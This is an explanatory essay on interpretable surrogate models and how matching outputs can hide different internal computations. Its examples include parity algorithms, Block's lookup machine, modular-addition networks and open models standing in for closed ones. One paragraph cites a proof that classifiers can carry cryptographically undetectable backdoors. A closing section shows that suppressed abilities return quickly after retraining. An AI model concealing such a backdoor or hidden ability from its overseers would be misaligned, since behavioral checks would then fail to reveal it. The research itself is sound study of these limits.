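# Behavioral agreement and mechanistic faithfulness in interpretable surrogate models

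## Surrogate models, functions and algorithms

A surrogate model is a simpler or more readable model that people use in place of a neural network to explain it. A neural network stores what it learns from data as numbers, many billions of them in the largest networks, and nobody can see from those numbers how it arrives at an answer. A surrogate gives people something they can follow, such as a short series of if-then rules. How much it explains depends on whether it only gives the same outputs as the network or also reaches them by the same steps. Researchers have mostly compared outputs because they are much easier to compare than steps, but a surrogate whose outputs match almost perfectly can still describe a computation the network never performs.

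### Networks and their internal states

The simplest design is the feedforward network. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which turns one list into another. Each layer is made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, after which the weights stay fixed.

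*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory of interpreting networks, contains an example small enough to work by hand. Its network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. One layer of three neurons computes

- y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and the output is half the sum of the three. For the inputs 3 and 5 the neurons take the values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. The method works because y₁ + y₂ is always the distance between the two numbers, and the sum of two numbers plus their distance is twice the larger one.

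The values 0, 2 and 8 are activations, which change with the input, unlike the weights. An internal state of a network is the activation of one or more neurons between the input and the output. Researchers can record internal states. They can also perform an intervention, which means overwriting an internal state and running the rest of the network from the new value.

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It breaks a text into short pieces and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each piece. Every layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at each position. The running total, called the residual stream, is the input to the next layer. To compare models, we can describe both designs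 using the definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), where a network is a sequence of functions, each of which maps the activations of one layer to those of the next.

### Why people build surrogates, and how

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik gave two reasons for wanting a readable version of a network in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in it, and a trained system may have found regularities in the data that scientists would like to know about. They could have trained a readable model directly on the data, but networks predicted better on many problems, so they extracted the readable model from the network.

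Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, a flow chart of tests on the input that ends in a classification. It runs the network on the training examples and on as many artificial inputs as it needs, then learns from the network's classifications. At each stage it extends the tree at the branch where it estimates that agreement with the network can increase most. The estimate is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network differ. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 tests and tried the method on four data sets, covering heart disease, votes in the US Congress and two problems in DNA analysis. The trees gave the same classification as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test examples. On all four data sets, they were also more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms had learned from the data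 alone. Oddly, the tree for one of the DNA problems matched the correct classification slightly more often (87.6% of examples) than it matched the network's (85.7%).

TREPAN builds its decision tree without examining the network's hidden neurons. Craven and Shavlik counted this as a strength, since the same procedure would work on a classifier that has no neurons. Other methods of the period treated each hidden neuron as a switch that is either on or off and produced rules for when it turns on. In earlier work, Craven and Shavlik had found that this type of method typically gave rule sets far too complex to understand, so TREPAN's trees were readable partly because they left out the network's internals.

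Most stand-alone surrogates still follow this pattern. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put it in one formula. Given a model h, choose the surrogate g from some class of readable models so as to minimize

L(g, h) + λR(g),

where L measures how far g departs from h, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The readable class may contain decision trees, rule lists (if-then rules applied in a fixed order) or linear formulas with few terms. In a related technique, distillation, a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". When L compares outputs, as it does in these methods, nothing in the formula refers to the inside of h.

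Another approach replaces only some of the network's parts. Researchers swap one component, such as the MLP in a single layer, for a more readable one trained to do the same job. The leading example is the transcoder, a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input. Researchers who explain a network with such a surrogate make a stronger claim than they would with a decision tree, because the surrogate keeps the network's layout and so implies that information passes through the same places in the same order. But each replacement is still trained to match an output, and it may compute that output differently from the original component.

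### Three kinds of match

*Behavioral agreement*, or fidelity, is the degree to which a surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier, it is the proportion of test inputs x₁, …, xₙ for which g(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ). Craven and Shavlik reported this proportion as a percentage. A fidelity score means little unless the set of inputs is known, because the same surrogate can score very differently on another set.

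*Functional equivalence* is stricter. It requires g(x) = h(x) for every input, tested or not. This is sometimes achievable. Vidal and Schiffer, whose work Vidal and Ferry review, showed how to turn an ensemble of decision trees, which combines the predictions of many trees, into a single tree that computes exactly the same function. This can take a lot of computation. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. One compromise between the two standards is to require exact agreement only on inputs that could plausibly occur.

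A surrogate is *mechanistically faithful* if it reaches its outputs through the same intermediate steps as the network. Sutter and colleagues supply a standard way to write down these steps. They treat a task as a function, which specifies only the output for each input. An algorithm is a graph of input, inner and output nodes, in which each inner node takes its value from the nodes that feed into it. Many different graphs can compute the same function, so a surrogate can be functionally equivalent to the network without being mechanistically faithful, which also requires their graphs to match.

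The literature has given far more attention to surrogate models' outputs than to the reasoning behind them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. For surrogate models, it found 34 publications that compare outputs and three that compare reasoning. The counts cover original proposals, so they reveal little about how often people use each measure.

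The vocabulary is also inconsistent. Craven and Shavlik use "fidelity" to mean agreement between outputs, while Dembinsky and colleagues use it for how well an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" when it is functionally equivalent to the original, regardless of how it works inside. Craven and Shavlik's 1995 usage is the most convenient because it leaves "faithfulness" free to describe a match between the internal workings of the surrogate and the original.

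### Two algorithms with the same outputs

A small example separates the three notions. Take four bits, a, b, c and d, each of them 0 or 1.

- Algorithm P works out whether a = b and whether c = d, and returns 1 if those two answers are the same and 0 if they differ.
- Algorithm Q works out whether a = c and whether b = d, and then does the same with its two answers.

In the table, 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no".

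| a b c d | a = b | c = d | Output of P | a = c | b = d | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both algorithms return 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. Both return 1 on the input 0 0 0 0, and every other input can be reached from it by changing one bit at a time. Each bit enters exactly one of P's two comparisons and exactly one of Q's, so each change reverses one intermediate answer in each algorithm and therefore both outputs. P and Q thus agree on all 16 possible inputs, which means they are functionally equivalent and no test of outputs can distinguish them.

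P's intermediate variables are (a = b) and (c = d), and neither occurs in Q. Each of P's variables takes the same value as each of Q's on exactly 8 of the 16 inputs, which is the agreement expected by chance.

P comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which uses it to model a task from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. Suppose that a and b stand for two shapes, and c and d for the expressions on two faces. P and Q then give very different accounts of how a child solves the task. If P is correct, some internal state of the child registers whether the two faces match. If Q is correct, no such state need exist, and the child is instead comparing shapes with faces.

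Geiger and colleagues also describe a third algorithm with the same outputs. It computes (a = b) and stores the result, but separately computes the whole four-bit answer in one step and outputs that, so nothing depends on the stored value. A surrogate that listed (a = b) as a step towards the answer would be wrong, even though the value is present and correct on every input. Mechanistic faithfulness therefore requires that the shared steps produce the outputs.

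The same contrast arises in networks. Geiger and colleagues construct a ReLU network that computes P. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c). The first two add up to u, the distance between a and b, and the other two add up to v, the distance between c and d. On bits, u is 0 when a = b and 1 otherwise, so the first pair of neurons encodes P's variable (a = b). The second pair likewise encodes (c = d). The remaining layers compute ReLU(|u − v| − 0.99(u + v)), which is 0 when u and v are equal and 0.01 when they differ. An output of 0 counts as the answer 1. Swapping the first-layer weights of b and c produces a network that computes Q.

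The two networks give identical outputs on the 16 four-bit strings, but they accept any real numbers, and their outputs can differ on other inputs. For a = 0, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the P network produces 0.005, which counts as the answer 0, while the Q network produces 0, which counts as the answer 1. The algorithms are functionally equivalent because they are defined only on bits, whereas the networks have perfect behavioral agreement only on those 16 inputs.

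Some measures meant to test more than outputs would also miss the difference between P and Q. One measure of internal faithfulness that Dembinsky and colleagues describe scores how much each input contributes to a prediction and checks whether the network and surrogate rank the same inputs highest. Another looks for small changes to an input that would alter the prediction and checks whether they are the same for both models. P and Q are the same function, so they must receive the same contribution scores if those scores come from outputs alone, as they do in some common methods. Flipping any single bit is also the smallest change that alters the answer for both. Telling P and Q apart requires access to their intermediate values, for instance by setting (a = b) by hand and seeing what changes.

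## Whether matching outputs is evidence of matching computation

P and Q agree on every input and still work differently. A high fidelity score can nevertheless look like good evidence about a network's mechanism, because close agreement over thousands of inputs would be a strange coincidence if the surrogate and network had nothing in common inside. Written out in full, the inference from fidelity to mechanism has four steps:

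1. The surrogate agrees with the network on the tested inputs.
2. So it agrees with the network on all inputs.
3. Models that agree on all inputs compute in the same way.
4. So the surrogate shows how the network works.

### From tested inputs to all inputs

Step 1 is a measurement, and the agreement is rarely perfect. A small disagreement can matter a great deal, depending on where it falls. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied a simple case in which the network predicts a number and the surrogate is a linear formula. If f is the network and g is the linear formula closest to it in mean squared error, then

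linearity score = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means that the formula reproduces the network exactly. A score of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the network's average output.

Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, which most people would call high fidelity. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² (the share of the variation in costs that a model accounts for) of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on the data and 0.67 for the linear surrogate. The surrogate lost all of the network's advantage over the ordinary linear model and did worse than that model.

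On the same data, no linear formula can beat the best linear fit, so a linear surrogate could never have kept the network's advantage. Losing that advantage had surprisingly little effect on fidelity, because everything that made the network better than a linear model lay in the 8% of variation that the surrogate missed. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is probably specific to this network. The best linear imitation of a network can do worse than the best linear fit only if the network's errors follow a linear pattern, which more training would usually remove.

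Fidelity also varies between groups of inputs. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. It was again about 0.65 for the highest-income tenth, even though the surrogate was more accurate than the network there and less accurate in the middle range.

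A surrogate can match a network on every input tested and still differ from it on others. Suppose the two agree on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs of 300 bits each. If they differed on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no difference would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that they differ on fewer than 3 inputs in 10,000. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible 300-bit inputs, so this still allows about 6 × 10⁸⁶ disagreements. The estimate also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter a classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find, by querying the original and altered versions, even one input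 on which they differ.

Researchers still need step 3 to draw conclusions about mechanism, even when they can prove full equivalence or need agreement only on a stated kind of input.

### From the same function to the same steps

The best-known counterexample to step 3 comes from philosophy. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps choosing the replies by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say.

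A simple machine stores the list. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one, and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. It can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If the programmers predicted Aunt Bertha's replies perfectly, she and the machine would be functionally equivalent for that hour.

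*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes. The case against step 3 does not depend on whether Block or the reply is right. Aunt Bertha presumably remembers things and draws conclusions, while the machine searches a list, so their steps differ whether or not either is intelligent.

Lookup is an extreme case, but Block also gave an ordinary one. A machine built to draw inferences from English sentences could apply complicated rules to the English directly, or it could translate each sentence into a logical notation and apply simpler rules to that. The two designs could reach the same conclusions through different computations, as some networks trained on the same task do.

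Psychologists face the same problem when they model human thought. In Zenon Pylyshyn's terms, two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn calls the set of basic operations the functional architecture. The architecture matters because a single step on one machine may take many steps on another. A computer with addressable memory can fetch an item by its name in one operation, but a machine that keeps its symbols on a long tape, as in Alan Turing's original design, needs a series of operations to do the same. Pylyshyn concluded that a model cannot count as strongly equivalent to a mental process until independent evidence has narrowed down the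 architecture.

The evidence he had in mind includes people's reports of their thoughts while they solve a problem, their eye movements and their reaction times. Researchers have also learned from errors, using children's subtraction mistakes, which had looked like random slips, to work out detailed models of how the children subtract. Most of this evidence is behavior, but it is much richer than a fidelity score, which counts agreements and disagreements without recording their pattern.

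Some of these methods work better on neural networks than others. Reaction times are little use for a feedforward network, which normally performs the same number of operations on every input. But researchers can record and change any internal state of a network, whereas neuroscientists, as Geiger and colleagues note, have limited access to brains. This access may be essential. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that the usual psychological evidence cannot decide between rival computational models unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state. Researchers can look for such a correspondence in a network, but they must restrict which mappings count. Putnam and Searle argued that, without restrictions, almost any system implements almost any computation.

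The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in *Vision* (1982), which describes information-processing systems at three levels: what they compute and why, the representations and algorithm they use, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. P and Q are the same at the first level and differ at the second. If "compute in the same way" in step 3 means only "compute the same function", the step is true by definition and adds nothing to step 2. If it means "use the same algorithm", P and Q are a counterexample.

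Algorithms can be described in more or less detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a standard procedure for training networks. Adam is one version of it, with its own rule for updating the weights, and a program that runs Adam must also fix details such as the learning rate. Two programs may therefore use the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at another. Anyone who claims that a surrogate is mechanistically faithful has to specify which steps it shares with the network.

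Without step 3, step 4 has little support. The surrogate's form adds none, because researchers choose that form before they examine the network. TREPAN produces a decision tree for any classifier, and Eshbaugh's method produces a linear formula for any network that predicts a number. The tests in the tree may reflect steps in the network, or they may be the most compact way for a tree to imitate the network's outputs.

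### What a limit on size rules out

Behavior can still rule out mechanisms if we also know how large the system is. Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large to exist. He started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Supposing that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, he calculated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Researchers who study a trained network want to know how an existing machine works, so they can dismiss mechanisms that would not fit inside it.

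A table that gives an answer for every string of n bits needs 2ⁿ entries. For n = 20, this is 1,048,576 entries, or 128 kilobytes if each answer is a single bit. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 320,000 bits of storage, so it could not hold an arbitrary table of that size. A network with a million such weights would have room for 30 such tables. Whether size rules out lookup at n = 20 therefore depends on the network.

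For n = 300, the table needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. The observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no physical system could store the table. A system could still pass a test by storing answers to the test questions, so the inputs have to be new. Suppose the task is to report whether the number of ones in a 300-bit string is even. A table with a trillion entries would almost certainly contain none of the strings in a new random sample, and the chance of guessing 100 answers correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰. A system that gets all 100 right must be using some regularity in the task.

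This does let us infer something about mechanism from behavior, but it leaves many mechanisms possible. P and Q each solve the four-bit version of this task with three comparisons. There are 15 ways to arrange three comparisons so that each bit is used once, and all of them give the same outputs. For 300 bits, there are 299 comparisons and more than 10⁷⁰⁰ arrangements. Each arrangement has its own set of intermediate values, but the arrangements are all the same size, so a size limit that excludes the table cannot distinguish between them.

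A system of limited size can also combine memory with rules. Block suggested that a machine might converse as well as most people with a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. A network could likewise store the answers to common inputs and use rough rules for the rest.

Block also argued that people who add a resource limit to a behavioral definition of intelligence have already conceded his point, because the limit is a condition on what happens inside the system. The evidence against a lookup table here likewise combines behavior with a fact about the network's interior, though this fact is easy to obtain.

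### What competent behavior implies about internal models

Several recent theorems go further and show that an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) must contain particular information to behave sufficiently well.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. They represent the environment as a causal model, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk. Suppose the doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect each other.

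According to the theorem, if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large class, its decisions determine the causal model of all the variables that influence its success. The class consists of changes that alter a variable by a fixed rule, regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of such changes. The proof works by varying the mixture and finding the points where the best decision switches. These points determine the probabilities in the model and the direction of its arrows.

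The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although it may be told which change has occurred. Its decision must not affect the environment, which is true of a prediction but not of most actions. The best decision must also depend on what the environment is like. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because an exact coincidence in the probabilities can hide a variable's influence. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, they determine the model only approximately, and weak causal links may be missing.

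Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act repeatedly. The term "world model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities: the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that

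- the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities do not change;
- the agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random;
- for every goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

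√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.0075 when n = 10,001. Agents that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore encode more accurate information.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice of two goals. Both require it to return to state s and take action a 100 times. The agent achieves the first goal if it lands in s′ at most r times, and the second if it lands there more than r times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If P is 0.3, the best agent pursues the second goal while r is below 30 and switches to the first when r reaches 30, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of P. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, making the estimate less exact.

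Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result depends heavily on the range of goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

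A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices give a good estimate of the transition's probability. For other transitions, its behavior may give a misleading picture of the environment.

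If a network and its surrogate both meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, they must encode nearly the same transition probabilities. But the theorem holds for agents of any design, including a lookup table. Someone could work out the transition probabilities from a table that lists the best action for every state, every goal up to the maximum length, and every stage of progress towards that goal, even though the table never calculates a probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but leave open whether the agent uses one to plan. The theorem would therefore apply equally to both systems even if the network planned each action by predicting its consequences and the surrogate retrieved a stored response.

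## Trained networks that behave alike and differ inside

People designed P, Q and Block's machine to make a point. Training might still produce the same mechanism whenever it produces the same behavior, and outputs would then be a good guide to mechanism in practice. Researchers have examined this most closely with modular addition, a task small enough for them to check every input.

### Clock and Pizza

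Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. A network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs. Its networks represent each number as a vector, combine the two vectors, and give each of the 59 answers a score, or logit. The answer with the highest logit is the output.

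In many of these networks, training arranges the vectors in circles. On each circle, the number a lies at the angle wa, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency and sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a small transformer, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

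- cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The logit for a candidate answer c is then cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead. Their average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

a point on the line at half the required angle. An MLP then doubles the angle, and the logit for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c). The doubling needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

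On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 lie at 300° and 90°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the center to the rim, and doubling 15° also gives 30°. The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close and produce a weak signal. Extra circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain values of the difference between the two numbers.

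They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- *Gradient symmetricity* is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. In the Pizza algorithm only the sum of the vectors matters, so the responses are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.
- *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts.

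A standard one-layer transformer scored 33% for gradient symmetricity and 0.85 for distance irrelevance, which suggests it uses the Clock algorithm. A transformer with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight, scored 99% and 0.17, which suggests it uses the Pizza algorithm. On single circles from the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

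Both networks answer every question correctly, so their answers are identical. But logits are also outputs, and distance irrelevance, which is computed only from logits, distinguishes the two networks. Whether they agree in behavior therefore depends on whether the comparison includes logits or only answers.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. Networks with weak attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention learned the Clock, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. They attribute this to attention's ability to multiply vectors, which the Clock requires, while extra width mainly benefits the linear layers. Many networks fitted neither description. Among networks with perfect accuracy, only 34% of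 those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work.

The account of the Pizza algorithm also had a gap, because the evidence for one step was behavioral. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and checked its outputs to establish that it doubles the angle.

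### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits modular addition into smaller problems. For example, to find a sum modulo 91, we can find its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If these are 3 and 10, the answer is 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 has both remainders.

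The theorem cannot split up a prime number such as 59. McCracken and colleagues found that first-layer neurons instead closely follow the formula cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), with constant phases φ and φ′. They proved that these neurons respond to groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle. Each circle groups the numbers differently, so a few circles can single out one answer. Their theorem implies that five randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with at least 90% probability, to give the correct answer, which scores 5, a lead of 0.5 over each of the other 58. Trained networks of this type typically use three to seven frequencies.

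McCracken and colleagues accept that networks can carry out this algorithm in different ways, as programs can with stochastic gradient descent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency formed the disc that averaging produces, not the circle that a Clock would produce. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions of these pairs, the standard and constant-attention networks were 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from a design that places the vectors for a and b side by side instead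 of adding them.

Across many networks, the two attention designs still differed strongly in gradient symmetricity, by 0.78 on the same kind of scale, although neither of the 2023 measurements could classify every case. Some neurons in the standard networks also responded directly to a + b, so attention did a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires. The side-by-side design kept the coordinates of a and b separate in its first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same algorithm because averaging is a simple projection of the separate coordinates.

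The example therefore shows that perfect accuracy does not determine a network's intermediate steps, but it no longer shows that training produces unrelated algorithms. At a coarse level, a surrogate that narrows down the answer one frequency at a time would be faithful to all these networks. At a finer level, a surrogate that averages a and b is wrong about a network that keeps them separate. Researchers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites the unifying work but still presents Clock and Pizza as evidence of multiple solutions.

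Larger networks can solve the same task differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answers questions about hours, days and months by first performing ordinary addition and then converting the sum to the relevant cycle. To find the month four months after October, for example, it would compute 14 and convert that to 2, for February. A small network that performs modular addition in one step would be a poor guide to this mechanism even if it gave the same answers.

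### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

Companies often give outsiders access only to a language model's outputs. Researchers can instead study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope their findings also apply to the closed one. The open model then serves as a surrogate, although nobody built it for that purpose. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

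Their main data set, BoolQ, contains 3,270 passages with a true-or-false question about each. They compared models at three levels, using r², the squared correlation, as the measure of agreement:

- For predictions, they compared each model's log-odds, ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false), which express both its answer and its confidence.
- For attributions, they removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared the resulting changes in ℓ.
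- For internal mechanisms, they compared how much attention five of the open models paid to each sentence and how removing it changed the model's final internal vector. They measured the size of that change and its alignment with the direction that separates "true" from "false".

| Quantity compared | Median r² between models |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.72 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.45 |
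| Effect of removing a single word | 0.17 |
| Attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.84 |
| Alignment of the internal change | 0.20 |

Agreement at one level poorly predicted agreement at the next. Across seven test settings, models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Attention was even less informative. The smallest Qwen model attended to the same sentences as the larger Qwens, but its predictions matched the other models' poorly. One model's attention typically explained less than 1% of the variation in another model's attributions.

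The alignment scores help explain this. The change in log-odds is the size of the change in the internal vector multiplied by that change's alignment and a constant. Measurements from the models agreed on how much a missing sentence changed the vector, but far less on how strongly the change pointed towards "true" or "false".

Part of the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions comes from mixing questions with different answers. If two models give high log-odds to true statements and low ones to false statements, their log-odds correlate even if their confidence on individual questions does not. Median agreement was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions on questions whose answer is "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 on questions whose answer is "false". When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more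 than predictions did. The results therefore do not show that models generally agree on answers more than on reasons. But an attribution score of 0.45 is still low, since repeated measurements gave at least 0.91.

An open model can still be useful in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. For the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. For the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases where the guess was reliable.

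Removing a sentence changes the model's internal states only through the input, so attribution fidelity is another form of behavioral agreement, measured on shortened prompts. A low score shows that two models are different functions, but two models could score high without sharing a mechanism, as with P and Q.

### Matched outputs and suppressed abilities

The language models differed in their outputs as well as in size and design. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared networks that were much more alike, as part of a study of unlearning, the attempt to remove an ability from a trained network.

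One experiment used two networks of the same design, each with 100 million weights. The first was trained on a billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English and a billion of Korean, and the second, the oracle, on English alone. Two "students" were then trained to copy the oracle's outputs on text in both languages. One student started with the bilingual network's weights and the other with random weights. Both students' outputs came very close to the oracle's, so the first student no longer appeared to know Korean.

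Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates. The student that began as the bilingual network learned Korean quickly, while the student that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate, and also in an experiment with larger networks where the missing ability was multiplication and division.

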